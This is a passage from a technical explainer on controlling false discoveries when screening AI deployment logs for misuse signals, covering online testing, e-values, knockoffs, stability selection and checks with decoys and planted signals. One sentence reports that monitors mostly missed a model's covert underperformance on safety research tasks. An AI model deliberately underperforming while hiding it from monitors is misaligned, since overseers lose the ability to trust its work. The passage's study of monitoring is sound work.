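Statisticians have also developed methods for online testing, where tests arrive one after another with no known end. The analyst decides on each hypothesis when its p-value arrives, using only the results so far. *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (Robertson, Wason and Ramdas, 2022) reviews these methods, most of which control the false discovery rate.

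The simplest method, alpha-spending, divides a total error probability among all the tests. If a team with a total of 0.05 tests 1,000 signals a week for a year, each test gets 0.05/52,000, or about one in a million. With alpha-investing, discoveries restore some of the error budget. Each test subtracts an amount φ from the budget and is run at level φ/(1 + φ), and each discovery adds φ + α, where α is the target error rate. In the alpha-investing example, the team tests one new signal a week, starts with a budget of 0.05 and uses α = 0.05.

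| Week | Budget before | Price | Test level | p-value | Retain? | Budget after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.20 | No | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.03 | No | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.002 | Yes | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.0196 | 0.015 | Yes | 0.13 |

The discovery in week 3 allows a more lenient test in week 4, which the fourth signal passes. It would have failed if the team had divided its 0.05 evenly over five weeks. Relaxing later tests after a discovery makes sense for a false discovery rate because each discovery lengthens the list and so leaves room for more errors. But a team could exploit this by repeatedly "discovering" a signal it already knew to be real. Each repeat would add 0.05 that it could use to test doubtful signals more leniently, so every test has to concern a new question.

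Alpha-investing in its original form controls only the ratio of expected false discoveries to expected discoveries, not the false discovery rate itself. LORD, which comes from *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (2016), controls the false discovery rate when the tests are independent. It chooses the test levels α₁, α₂ and so on so that, at every time t,

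(α₁ + α₂ + … + α_t) / max(R, 1) ≤ α,

where R is the number of discoveries so far. The sum in the numerator estimates the number of false discoveries as if every signal were uninformative. *SAFFRON* (2018) describes a method that also estimates how many signals are uninformative. It charges nothing for tests with p-values below a chosen cutoff, such as 0.5, so a stream with many real signals keeps more of its budget.

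A log screen may have too few real signals to benefit much from either method. Robertson and colleagues simulated 1,000 tests at a target of 5%. Alpha-spending found fewer than 20% of the real effects. An improved version of LORD found substantially more, except when real effects were very rare. SAFFRON found more than that version only when more than 5% of the hypotheses were real. In the running example, ten of 1,000 candidates might be real, or 1%. Uncorrected testing did worst at that level, with a false discovery rate of 65%.

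Weekly screens produce candidates in batches. *The Power of Batching in Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2019) adapts the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to batches by setting each batch's level based on earlier discoveries. The method reduces to ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg when there is only one batch, and to LORD when each batch contains one hypothesis. It assumes that the p-values of uninformative signals are independent of one another and of all other p-values, which is not true when candidates are correlated. *Online error control for platform trials* (2022) describes a variant, BatchPRDS, that allows positive dependence within a batch but requires different batches to be independent. BatchPRDS fits weekly log screens most closely, provided that successive screens share no conversations or accounts.

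### Dependent tests and e-values

When screens share data, ordinary p-values can fail even if each one is correct by itself. Online methods use past results to determine the next test, so the next p-value has to be valid given those results. It isn't valid with a four-week window, where an uninformative signal that has just passed one screen has an 11% chance of passing the next instead of 0.005%. *SCORE* (2026) simulated streams in which each statistic was correlated with the one before. All 12 methods compared kept the false discovery rate below 5% when their evidence was valid given the past, but control failed badly with p-values that were valid only individually.

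There are some remedies if only nearby tests depend on each other. *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON* (2021) proves that LORD, SAFFRON and alpha-investing still control the false discovery rate when that dependence is positive. *Asynchronous Online Testing of Multiple Hypotheses* (Zrnic, Ramdas and Jordan, 2018) gives each test a "conflict set" of other tests whose results may be related to its own, and sets its level without using their results. For a four-week window screened weekly, the conflict set would include the three previous screens. Campaigns that last for months would make it much larger.

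E-values avoid these assumptions about how tests depend on one another. An e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the signal is uninformative, so a large value is unlikely to occur by chance. The team can build one by betting on pairs of conversations, one harmful and one harmless, as reviewers add them. It starts with a total of 1 and bets half of the total that the harmful conversation in each new pair will have the higher signal value. The total is multiplied by 1.5 if it does and by 0.5 if it doesn't. If the signal is uninformative, both outcomes are equally likely, so the total averages 1 and has at most a 1/20 chance of ever reaching 20. Eight correct pairs in a row would bring it to 25.6. The team can check the total after every pair and stop at any time, which would invalidate an ordinary p-value.

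Xu and Ramdas (2023), in *Online multiple testing with e-values*, use this property in a method called e-LOND, which controls the false discovery rate under any dependence between tests. It makes a discovery at test t if the e-value is at least

1 / (αγ_t(R + 1)),

where R is the number of earlier discoveries and the weights γ_t add up to at most 1. The corresponding method for p-values, r-LOND, has to divide its test levels by a further factor, which is about 11 after 52,000 tests.

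The requirements are still severe. With α = 0.1 and equal weights for 52,000 tests, the first discovery requires an e-value of 520,000, or 33 correct pairs in a row in the betting example. The second requires an e-value half as large. *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (Xu, Fischer and Ramdas, 2026) presents versions of e-LOND that never make fewer discoveries than the original and sometimes make more. The computation per decision grows with the square of the number of tests so far in one version, but only with the logarithm in another. The paper mentions language-model agents that propose and test hypotheses in sequence as one reason such methods are needed. An agent that reads logs and suggests new risk signals would be an example.

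### Selection frequencies are not evidence of this kind

None of these online methods can use a selection frequency directly. A frequency of 0.97 is not a p-value, because it is not the probability that an uninformative signal would produce such a result. Selection frequencies technically qualify as e-values because they always lie between 0 and 1, but that range also means they can never reach the 20 needed for a single test at the 5% level.

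The result of a whole screen can be converted into an e-value. The conversion is derived here and relies on the assumptions of the original theorem, under which an uninformative signal passes with a probability of at most 0.00098. If a signal gets a value of 1/0.00098, or about 1,020, when it passes and 0 when it fails, the average for an uninformative signal is at most 1, as an e-value requires. This is far below the 520,000 that e-LOND requires. But if the team splits the year into 26 two-week periods, with independent data in each week, it can multiply the values from the two weekly screens. A signal that passes both then has an e-value of about one million. There are now 26,000 tests instead of 52,000, so the first discovery requires only 260,000, and the signal qualifies. This rule is much the same as keeping signals that pass two weeks in a row.

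In *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control*, Sun, Cai and Zhong (2025) run a randomised selection method many times, rank the signals by their combined scores across runs, and keep as many from the top as the runs selected on average. If the method reports only which signals it selected, the signals can be ranked by selection frequency instead. They prove that this procedure controls the false discovery rate in large samples, provided the repeated method already controls it in each run. A lasso that picks 28 signals per half-sample does not meet this condition, because it picks 28 even when none are real.

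### When the logs change

Even with perfect error control, a screen's result describes only the traffic it was run on. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that after a model update or a change in how people use a system, the operator may need to suspend guarantees based on old data and rebuild them.

A signal that fails a later screen was not necessarily a false selection. Suppose a keyword identifies a group that resells malware, and the team bans its accounts. The keyword then disappears from the harmful conversations, and the next screen drops it. If the team also switches off the monitor, it may miss the group returning with new accounts and the same wording. A monitor that costs little to run is therefore worth keeping when the team knows why it has stopped finding matches. If the group has changed its wording instead, the monitor is useless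 and the team needs a new signal. The screen drops the keyword in both cases, so the team has to record bans and model updates alongside its lists of selected signals.

Labels can drift as well, especially when a language model assigns them. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) studies teams that use a language model as a judge to track product quality. If the scores fall, either the product has become worse or the provider has changed the judge. To tell which, Li has the current judge regularly rescore an anchor set of examples with fixed human labels. Since the examples never change, only a change in the judge can shift its scores on them. An e-value, built by betting on the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels, lets teams check continuously while keeping the overall risk of a false alarm fixed.

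In Li's tests, this method correctly identified a switch to a different model version as a change in the judge in all 60 runs. When the judge received stricter instructions, the method identified the cause correctly in 110 of 120 runs. When Li repeated a standard significance test on a rolling window after every observation, it raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed. A log-screening team could score an anchor set before each weekly screen. If the judge has changed, the team should relabel the older conversations before pooling them with new ones, because otherwise the lasso may select signals that track the date of the change.

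### Tracking a chosen risk

After turning a signal into a monitor, a team needs to know whether it still works. Zhang, Cai and colleagues introduced a method for this kind of question in February 2026, in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. A team using the method chooses a loss between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a false alert and 0 for a correct one, and measures its average during a period of normal operation. The method then tracks the average loss since monitoring began, and raises an alarm when the evidence is strong enough to conclude that this average exceeds the normal level by more than a set tolerance.

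Human labels are expensive, so the method combines a few of them with many labels from a model. At each step, the estimated loss is

(average loss on unlabelled cases, using the model's labels) + (average difference between true loss and model-based loss on labelled cases).

The second term corrects the model's bias on average, however bad the model is. A better model makes the estimate more precise, so alarms come earlier.

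The method guarantees that, if the average loss never exceeds the tolerance, the probability of any alarm during the entire monitoring period is at most a chosen δ. This holds however the traffic changes, provided that the cases sampled at each step are independent draws from the traffic at that step. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a language model that answered questions, with one human label and 15 unlabelled cases per step, and made the questions harder from step 200. The true average loss passed the tolerance at step 280. The method raised an alarm at around step 500, compared with 530 for a method that used only the human labels. In runs without a harmful change, the false-alarm rate stayed below its target throughout.

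Averaging over the whole period makes the method slow to detect late changes. Suppose a monitor works normally for 50 weeks, its loss then rises by 0.10, and the tolerance is 0.05. The average since the start will not exceed the tolerance for another 50 weeks, even with perfect measurements. The team can restart the average after each model update, but every restart adds its own chance of a false alarm.

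*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a similar method, E-valuator, which limits false alerts within a single conversation. After each step of a model's work, E-valuator updates an e-value, the ratio of how likely the scores so far would be in a failed run to how likely they would be in a successful one. It raises an alert when the ratio reaches 1/α. In its exact form, this keeps the chance of ever flagging a successful run at or below α, however many steps the run has.

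Both methods track something the team has already chosen, and neither selects signals. If Zhang and colleagues' method shows that a monitor has deteriorated, the team has to run another screen to find a replacement, and that screen adds to the year's expected number of false selections.

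## Would another method of controlling false discoveries do better?

Which method does better depends on what the team wants to know about each signal. Testing one signal at a time finds marginal associations with harm, which ignore the other candidates. The lasso, and therefore stability selection, is meant to find conditional associations, which remain once the values of all the other candidates are known. In the earlier example, the amount of code in a conversation had only a marginal association with harm.

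Marginal tests can miss real signals. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with two signals, each present in a random half of cases. The outcome occurs when exactly one of them is present, so together they determine the outcome, but neither predicts it alone. An ordinary lasso would miss them too, because it only adds up separate effects. A random forest could find them because it allows for combinations.

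The conditional definition can rule out useful signals when the data also include their total. In the earlier example of failed calls for four tools and their total, each of the five numbers can be calculated from the other four, so all five count as uninformative, even if failed calls are a strong sign of misuse. The team should drop such totals first.

### Correcting p-values

The Bonferroni correction, which tests each of m signals at α/m, keeps the expected number of false selections, E(V), at or below α, however the signals are correlated. This holds even when α is as large as 1, so a team that accepts an average of one false selection per screen can test each of 1,000 candidates at 1/1,000 = 0.001. If the p-values are valid, this gives the same limit as stability selection and doesn't require the exchangeability assumption.

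The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate instead. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the kth with kα/m. The table shows the results for five invented p-values with α = 0.05, next to those from Bonferroni and from Benjamini–Yekutieli, a stricter variant of Benjamini–Hochberg.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni cutoff | Benjamini–Hochberg cutoff | Benjamini–Yekutieli cutoff |
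|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0044 |
| 2 | 0.022 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0088 |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.0131 |
| 4 | 0.035 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.0175 |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0219 |

Benjamini–Hochberg keeps the signal in row 4, the lowest row whose p-value is within its cutoff, and every signal above it. This includes the second signal, even though its p-value exceeds its own cutoff. The other two methods keep only the first signal.

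The rule works because, with m candidate signals, a p-value cutoff of t lets through at most mt uninformative ones on average. If the screen retains R signals, their estimated false share is mt/R, and the rule uses the largest cutoff that keeps this share at or below α. *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (Wang, 2022) gives short proofs that, when the p-values are independent, the false discovery rate equals α times the share of candidates that are uninformative.

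The same bound on the rate holds under a weaker condition, positive regression dependence on a subset (PRDS). A set of possible p-value lists is increasing if raising any p-value in a list never takes that list out of the set. PRDS requires that, for every uninformative signal k and every increasing set A, the probability that the p-values fall in A, given that signal k's p-value is at most x, never decreases as x grows. *False Discovery Rate and Localizing Power* (2024) describes the condition more simply as requiring that a small p-value for an uninformative signal not make small p-values elsewhere less likely.

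Some pairs of log signals violate this. Suppose the team tests whether harmful conversations have a higher share of English text, and also whether they have a higher share of text in other languages. If chance makes one p-value small, it makes the other large.

The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction covers every form of dependence by dividing α by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is about 7.5 for 1,000 candidates. Without the correction, the worst-case false discovery rate at a 5% target is about 37%. The correction lowers the cutoff at rank 1 from 0.00005 to 0.0000067, and its cutoffs are stricter than Bonferroni's up to rank 7. When it would retain seven or fewer signals, Bonferroni would therefore retain at least as many, with a stronger guarantee, so the correction is of little use to a team that can investigate only ten signals.

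*Conditional calibration for false discovery rate control under dependence* (2020) notes that many researchers use plain Benjamini–Hochberg even where the PRDS condition fails. The survey *Type I error rate control for testing many hypotheses* (2010) cites simulations in which the method did well under realistic dependence. Candès and colleagues agree that the average share of false discoveries usually stays below the target, but warn that correlation makes this share vary widely from one screen to the next.

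### Splitting the sample

With sample splitting, which Movva and colleagues used, the team chooses signals on one part of the data and tests them on the other. If it picks 20 signals, it can test each at a significance level of 1/20 = 0.05 and still expect at most one false selection. However, splitting leaves less data for each step.

For marginal associations, we can calculate whether that tradeoff is worthwhile. The table gives each method's approximate chance of retaining a real signal among 1,000 candidates, with a limit of one false selection. The signal's average differs between harmful and harmless conversations by an expected four standard errors in the full data. In this comparison, stability selection also tests signals one at a time and uses its worst-case bound.

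| Method | Chance of retaining the signal |
|---|---|
| One test on all the data, at 0.001 | 76% |
| Stability selection with q = 14 and τ = 0.6 | 61% |
| Splitting: best 20 on one half, each tested at 0.05 on the other | 56% |
| Stability selection with q = 28 and τ = 0.9 | 35% |

If the candidates are independent, stability selection would make only about 0.2 false selections at τ = 0.6 and 0.01 at τ = 0.9, so its bound is loose and it misses real signals. Tighter bounds or integrated path stability selection would recover some of those signals. A team that wants only marginal associations can do better with a plain p-value cutoff, as long as its p-values correct for multiple conversations from the same account.

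Splitting the data is more useful when the first step doesn't produce valid p-values, as with the lasso or an analyst's hunches. But a regression on the 20 chosen signals tests whether each adds information beyond the other 19, not beyond the rest of the 1,000. Ren, Wei and Candès (2020), in *Derandomizing Knockoffs*, warn geneticists about this change of hypothesis in two-stage studies. In log screening, if the first step drops failed tool calls, the amount of code may pass the second step only because it correlates with them.

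### P-values for conditional associations

The usual p-values from logistic regression are unreliable when there are many signals. Candès and colleagues simulated datasets with 500 observations of 200 signals. The p-value of one uninformative signal was below 0.05 in 17% to 19% of datasets and below 0.001 in 1.5% to 2.3%. At those rates, a cutoff of 0.001 would let through 15 to 23 of 1,000 uninformative signals instead of one. Adding observations did not help when the number of signals grew in proportion. In another simulation, with 3,000 observations and 1,000 signals, applying Benjamini–Hochberg to these p-values gave a false discovery rate above 50% when the target was 10%.

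The problem is probably worse in the running example. With 1,000 signals and only 200 harmful conversations, some weighted sum of signals is likely to separate the harmful conversations perfectly from the rest, and ordinary logistic regression then has no finite solution.

Candès and colleagues propose a conditional randomisation test that gives valid p-values. It repeatedly replaces one signal's values with random draws that depend only on the other signals, refits the model each time and checks how often the fake values look as important as the real ones. In their experiment with 400 observations and 600 signals, this test found somewhat more real signals than knockoffs, their main method, but took about three years of computing time compared with six hours.

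### Knockoffs

Knockoffs are synthetic copies of the signals that serve as a control group. A copy has the same relationships with the other signals as its original does, but no link to the label beyond what the originals already carry. The team retains signals that predict harm clearly better than their copies. The version by Candès and colleagues, called model-X knockoffs, works as follows:

1. For each conversation, generate a copy of every signal from the signal values alone, without looking at the label. Swapping any set of signals with their copies must leave the joint distribution of all 2,000 columns unchanged.
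2. Fit a lasso to the 2,000 columns, and score each signal by W = |signal's weight| − |copy's weight|.
3. Find the smallest t above zero for which (1 + number of signals with W ≤ −t) / (number of signals with W ≥ t) is at most the target rate.
4. Retain every signal with W ≥ t.

An uninformative signal and its copy are interchangeable, so the signal's W, if it isn't zero, is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of signals with a W at or below −t therefore estimates how many uninformative signals have a W at or above t. If 24 signals have a W of at least 0.2 and one has a W of −0.2 or less, the estimated false share is (1 + 1)/24, or 8.3%, so a team with a 10% target can keep all 24. The proof holds for any relationship between the signals and the label, and for any measure of importance that treats originals and copies alike, including one from a random forest.

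Because of the added 1, the method retains either no signals or at least ten when the target is 10%, and either none or at least 20 when it is 5%. If a week's log contains five real signals, the most likely result is an empty list. Ren and colleagues instead use a version that limits E(V). It goes through the signals from largest to smallest absolute score, retains those with positive scores, and stops at the v-th negative one. With v = 1, the number of false selections behaves at worst like the number of heads before the first tail in a series of fair coin flips, which averages one. This version suits the team in the running example much better.

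### Knowing how the signals are distributed

The guarantee requires knowing the joint distribution of the signals, which the team has to estimate. Barber, Candès and Samworth (2018) prove in *Robust inference with knockoffs* that the worst-case false discovery rate rises in proportion to the error in estimating each signal's distribution given the others, so small errors are tolerable. In one simulation by Candès and colleagues with normally distributed signals, the rate stayed below its 10% target even when the estimated covariances were almost 100% off, and the method lost only about a fifth of its power to detect real signals. But Barber and colleagues point to cases where matching only the averages and covariances failed because the signals had heavy tails.

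An operator seems well placed to learn the distribution of the signals, since it has millions of unlabelled conversations. Oversampling harmful conversations does no damage by itself, because an uninformative signal has the same distribution in harmful and harmless conversations, given the other signals. However, the team finds many harmful conversations through existing alerts, which tend to pick out high values of particular signals, so copies modelled on ordinary traffic may not match those conversations.

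Standard knockoffs also treat each conversation as an independent draw, but conversations from the same account are dependent. If an account's country is the same in all its conversations but the knockoff copy varies between them, a chance pattern across accounts can favour the original over the copy. To avoid this, the team would have to generate copies for whole accounts or keep one conversation per account.

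Near-duplicate signals mainly reduce power. The simplest construction gives every signal the same correlation with its copy. If the candidates include ten malware classifiers with pairwise correlations of 0.95, the correlation between signal and copy has to be at least 0.9 for all 1,000 signals, and the lasso can then hardly distinguish originals from copies. More elaborate constructions let this correlation differ between signals. One of them reduced the average correlation between signal and copy from 0.92 to 0.43 on the genetic data that Candès and colleagues analysed.

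### Knockoffs on sparse-autoencoder features

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied model-X knockoffs to sparse autoencoder features, which a log screen might also use as candidates. The autoencoder had 32,768 features and was trained on one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model. Enkhbayar kept the 512 features with the highest average activation and used 4,096 labelled film-review sentences to find which ones predicted whether a sentence was positive or negative. At a target false discovery rate of 10%, the method selected 129 features, of which about 13 should be false if the guarantee holds.

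The assumptions probably do not hold. Enkhbayar drew the copies from a normal distribution with the features' estimated covariances, but autoencoder features are zero for many texts and never negative. One of the ten top-ranked features was active on only 5.2% of the sentences. A normal copy of it is almost never exactly zero and is often negative, so it is easy to distinguish from the original. The copies also reproduce only linear correlations. An uninformative feature that switches on and off together with an informative one could therefore predict sentiment better than its own copy, which would make its score more likely to be positive and push the false discovery rate above 10%.

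The rate may still have been 10% or lower. *Deep Knockoffs* (2018), which describes a neural network for generating more faithful copies, notes that even crude copies sometimes keep the error rate under control. It also gives tests for whether swapping originals and copies is detectable. Enkhbayar reports no such test and no trial on features known to be uninformative.

The selected features are probably informative as a group. The method could select 129 features at this target only if at most 11 had equally strong negative scores, whereas chance alone would have produced similar numbers of strong positive and negative scores. The ratio of average scores is weaker evidence. Enkhbayar reports that selected features had an average score 5.4 times the average absolute score of the rest, and treats a ratio of 2 to 3 as the usual standard for a meaningful result. But selecting the top quarter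 of normally distributed noise would give a ratio of about 2.

Enkhbayar also concludes that 75% of the features are noise or spurious correlations. A limit on false discoveries can't support that conclusion, because a real feature may fail if the test is too weak to detect it. The study used the equal-correlation construction, which often weakens the test.

### Combining several runs

Knockoffs involve random draws, so two runs on the same data can select different signals. Candès and colleagues ran the method ten times on genetic data from 4,913 people, 1,917 of whom had Crohn's disease. The runs selected an average of 18 groups of genetic variants. Of the 38 groups that appeared at least once, only five appeared in all ten runs.

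The groups selected more often were more reliable. Of the 18 groups selected in at least half of the runs, 13 overlapped with findings from a later study about ten times as large, compared with five of the 20 groups selected less often.

Ren and colleagues built a method on this, using the selection frequency from stability selection. They run the E(V) version many times with new copies and keep the signals selected in at least a share η of the runs. By Markov's inequality, a signal's chance of reaching η is at most its average selection frequency divided by η. So if the expected number of false selections is at most v in each run, the expected number in the final list is at most v/η, or 2v when η = 0.5. With 31 runs, that limit falls to v if higher selection counts are never more likely than lower ones for an uninformative signal. This assumption fitted their simulations.

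The frequencies mean something different here because every run uses all the data. A frequency of 1 shows only that the choice of copies didn't matter. As with the persistence ranking, a signal that matches the label by luck can be selected every time. The comparison with copies, rather than the repetition, protects against such lucky matches.

In simulations comparing the two methods, derandomised knockoffs found many more real signals than stability selection, but the settings gave stability selection little chance of matching them. The smaller simulation had 100 candidates, 30 of them real, and a limit of one false selection. With the threshold set at 0.75, the worst-case bound allows seven picks per half-sample, so at most nine signals can reach the threshold. Even the unimodal bound would raise this maximum only to about 13. With ten real signals among 1,000 candidates, stability selection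 would not face this ceiling.

*Derandomized knockoffs* (Ren and Barber, 2022) extends the idea to the false discovery rate. The method converts each run's result into e-values, which are lower in runs where more copies beat their originals, and averages them over the runs. It then keeps the k signals with the largest averages, where k is the largest number for which all k averages are at least m/(αk). The guarantee needs no further assumptions about dependence between runs. Sun and colleagues point out that correlated signals can still severely reduce the method's power.

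### Choosing a method

No published comparison covers all these methods on data resembling deployment logs. In the broadest relevant one, *High-dimensional regression in practice*, Wang, Mukherjee and colleagues (2020) tested seven regression methods, including the lasso and stability selection, in 2,394 simulated settings. No method was best overall. They recommend stability selection when avoiding false selections matters most, and the elastic net for finding as many real signals as possible among correlated candidates. They did not test knockoffs or corrected p-values, and mostly ran stability selection without a limit on E(V).

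For the running example, a p-value cutoff of 0.001 is the better choice if marginal associations are enough. For conditional associations, stability selection on whole accounts has the practical advantage of not needing a model of how 1,000 signals vary together. Knockoffs use all the data and don't need exchangeable selection, so they become more attractive if the team can build copies that pass the swap tests.

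| Method | What it limits | Correlated signals | Dependent entries | Repeated use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | Family-wise error rate, or E(V) with a looser cutoff | Limit holds | Needs p-values that allow for shared accounts | Limits add up |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | False discovery rate | Proved under PRDS | Same as Bonferroni | Covers one screen; online versions exist |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli | False discovery rate | Limit holds, but cutoffs are about 7.5 times stricter | Same as Bonferroni | Covers one screen |
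| Sample splitting | Whatever the second test limits | Depends on the second test | Each account must stay in one part | Needs fresh test data each time |
| Knockoffs | False discovery rate or E(V) | Limit holds if copies are accurate; near-duplicates reduce power | Needs copies that fit whole accounts | Covers one run; picking a favourite rerun breaks it |
| Derandomised knockoffs | E(V) or false discovery rate | Same as knockoffs | Same as knockoffs | Combines reruns on the same data; E(V) limits add up over new screens |
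| Stability selection | E(V) | Vote splitting hides real signals; overlap can break the limit | Draw whole accounts | Limits add up |

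## How can retained signals be checked against known answers?

Every error limit described so far depends on assumptions that a team can't fully verify on its own logs. But the team can run the same screen on data where it knows the right answer and count the mistakes. Each such check catches only some types of mistake.

### Shuffling the labels

In the simplest check, the team shuffles the labels at random, leaves the signal values unchanged and runs the whole screen again. Shuffling breaks any link between the signals and the label, so every signal the screen retains is a false selection. The average number of signals retained over 100 shuffles estimates E(V) for a log with no real signals, and the team can compare it with its limit of 0.98.

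The shuffle has to move labels by whole account, giving each account's list of labels to another account with the same number of conversations. If one user has five conversations labeled harmful, all five labels go to the same new user. Shuffling single conversations would remove the similarity among labels from the same account. The number of signals retained after shuffling could then look acceptable even if shared accounts were causing false selections in the real screen. Running both kinds of shuffle shows how much accounts affect that number. Each shuffled run also has to repeat every step that used the labels, including any ranking of the signals or late choice of threshold.

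Courtois and colleagues used shuffling to set the lasso's penalty, and their results show that a team can easily set it too low. For each of 20 shuffled datasets, they found the lowest penalty at which the lasso selected no candidates, then applied the median of the 20 to the real labels. In simulations with no real signals, this rule still selected at least one candidate in 35% to 41% of datasets. This is expected, because a median penalty is too low for about half of all signal-free datasets. A team that wants at most a 5% chance of any false selection should use the 95th percentile, which takes many more than 20 shuffles to estimate.

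Shuffling the labels can't reveal an irrelevant signal that was selected because it correlates with a real one. In the earlier example, the lasso selected the amount of code because it correlated with both malware requests and failed tool calls. Shuffling breaks the link between those two signals and the label, so correlating with them no longer makes the amount of code more likely to be selected.

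### Decoys

The team can test the screen on the real labels by adding decoys, which are columns it knows to be uninformative. Random numbers make poor decoys because real signals are often zero in most conversations and similar within an account. A better decoy is a copy of a real column with its values swapped between accounts in blocks, which preserves both properties. The team should leave decoys out of p, since counting them would misleadingly lower the error limit, as described earlier.

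A small number of decoys gives little evidence of whether a screen keeps false selections within its limit. Suppose a screen falsely selects about ten of every 1,000 uninformative candidates, ten times its limit. It would still have more than a one-in-three chance of retaining none of 100 decoys. The team can repeat the screen with fresh decoys, or check how close the decoys' selection frequencies come to the threshold.

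*Discovery of sparse, reliable omic biomarkers with Stabl* describes a selection method from biology based on this idea. Stabl adds artificial noise to the candidates and sets its threshold from the data. It narrowed datasets of 1,400–35,000 biological measurements down to 4–34 candidates.

Swapping values between accounts also destroys a decoy's correlations with the real signals, so decoys are no better than shuffled labels at detecting signals that were retained only because they correlate with a predictive one. Knockoffs are copies that keep those correlations, which makes them much harder to construct.

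### Planted signals

Neither check measures misses, and a screen with few false alarms can still miss many real signals. For example, OpenAI reported in November 2026, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, that its monitors had mostly missed a model's covertly poor work. To measure misses, a team can plant a signal of known strength by raising a decoy's values in harmful conversations by a set amount, then count how often the screen retains the decoy.

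The table gives the expected results for q = 28 and τ = 0.9 if the base selector tests signals one at a time. It compares 200 independent harmful conversations with 200 that come from 40 accounts and carry only as much information as 100 independent ones.

| Planted difference, in standard deviations | Retained, 200 independent conversations | Retained, 40 accounts with five each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5% | 1% |
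| 0.3 | 41% | 8% |
| 0.4 | 88% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 71% |

A team in the right-hand column learns almost nothing about weak signals from an empty list. It can also check for vote splitting by planting two near-duplicate signals together. If the screen keeps either one when it is planted alone but drops both when they are planted together, vote splitting is making the screen miss real signals.

Another way to plant signals is to keep the real table of signal values and invent the labels. Courtois and colleagues did this with drug reports. They repeatedly drew 100,000 real reports and 500 drugs, chose 0, 5 or 20 of the drugs as the true causes, and generated the outcome from those. A log-screening team could choose five of its own signals, generate labels from them and see what else the screen retains. This is the only check in this section that reliably exposes riders, because the real correlations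 are intact and the five chosen signals do predict the label.

Invented labels follow whatever formula the team wrote, and a logistic lasso can easily recover signals from a logistic formula. Real misuse may depend on combinations of signals, or show up in something the team never measured, and a test with planted signals can't reveal whether it does.

### Later weeks and new accounts

The checks so far use artificial answers. A team can also test its retained signals on later traffic and on accounts left out of the screen, and it learns more by changing the time period and the accounts separately. If a signal still works on the old accounts the next week but fails on new ones, it probably belongs to one campaign. If it works on new accounts in the same week but fails a month later, the traffic has probably changed.

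If a signal fails such a test, that is weak evidence against it when the new data are scarce, as they were in Schessl's hold-out test. For example, if a signal's true difference is 0.3 standard deviations and the new accounts contain 40 independent harmful conversations, a one-sided test at the 5% level would miss the difference about 40% of the time.

Testing on new data will not catch an error that recurs in that data. A rider will pass as long as the signals it resembles remain common, and so will a signal that predicts the labeler's habits.

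### Why rejecting every null is not enough

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (October 2026) examines what passing a test shows about a candidate. Its simplest example comes from physics, where researchers look for a few variables that predict their own future and can stand in for a complicated system. A rule that replaces every state with zero passes this test perfectly, since zero always follows zero. It passed on 124 of 129 chaotic systems while describing none of them. Stability has the same weakness. The base selector that always picks the first 28 columns gives each of them a selection frequency of 1, even though it uses no information about harm. Null controls, which are candidates known to be empty, are therefore necessary.

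The paper's test on sparse autoencoders shows why they are not sufficient. The researchers trained autoencoders on two layers of each of two small Pythia language models. They matched each feature with the word or word fragment that most often came next when the feature was active, relative to how common that fragment was overall. A feature passed if this enrichment was more than fourfold. For each of the four layers, they then tried a random direction, a scrambled feature, a noisy copy of a real feature and a feature that was hardly ever active. The enrichment test rejected all 16. (Sixteen is not many. If they were a random sample of possible nulls, an acceptance rate as high as 17% would still be consistent with this result.)

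Next, the researchers took the 150 most enriched features in each layer and removed each feature's contribution from the model, using texts that had not been used in the matching. If a feature served its matched fragment, removing it should have damaged predictions of that fragment more than other predictions. Of the 600 features, 405 had enough data and a suitable comparison feature, which was about equally active but matched to a different fragment. The expected damage appeared for 45% of those 405 features and 0.5% of the comparison features.

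Enrichment was therefore informative, but by this test more than half of the features that passed did not do what their label implied. To check whether the test itself was at fault, the researchers also removed directions they had constructed to affect the chosen fragment. The test often missed these positive controls in the larger model, so the result there is hard to interpret. In the smaller model, it detected 90% of them but supported only 40% of the enriched features, so poor sensitivity probably doesn't explain most of the shortfall. When the researchers instead switched features on where they were normally inactive, the share with support rose to 65%.

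A log-screening team can monitor for harm using a feature that predicts it, even if the feature doesn't affect the model's output. But if the team wants to prevent harm by suppressing the feature, it needs to test the suppression. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) reports experiments in which association correctly predicted the direction of the effect of removing a feature in only 17% to 35% of cases. Predictions based on the model's gradients, which measure how its output responds to small changes, were correct in 91% to 97%.

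### Drug-safety surveillance

The closest field with real known answers is drug safety, where health agencies search reports of suspected side effects for drugs that might have caused them. In *Propensity Score-Based Approaches in High Dimension for Pharmacovigilance Signal Detection*, Courtois, Pariente and colleagues (2018) used a French database of 452,914 reports covering 2,378 drugs and 6,617 kinds of event, or almost 16 million possible drug-event pairs. They describe the pairs selected by a screen as hypotheses for experts to investigate, which makes these pairs much like retained signals in a log.

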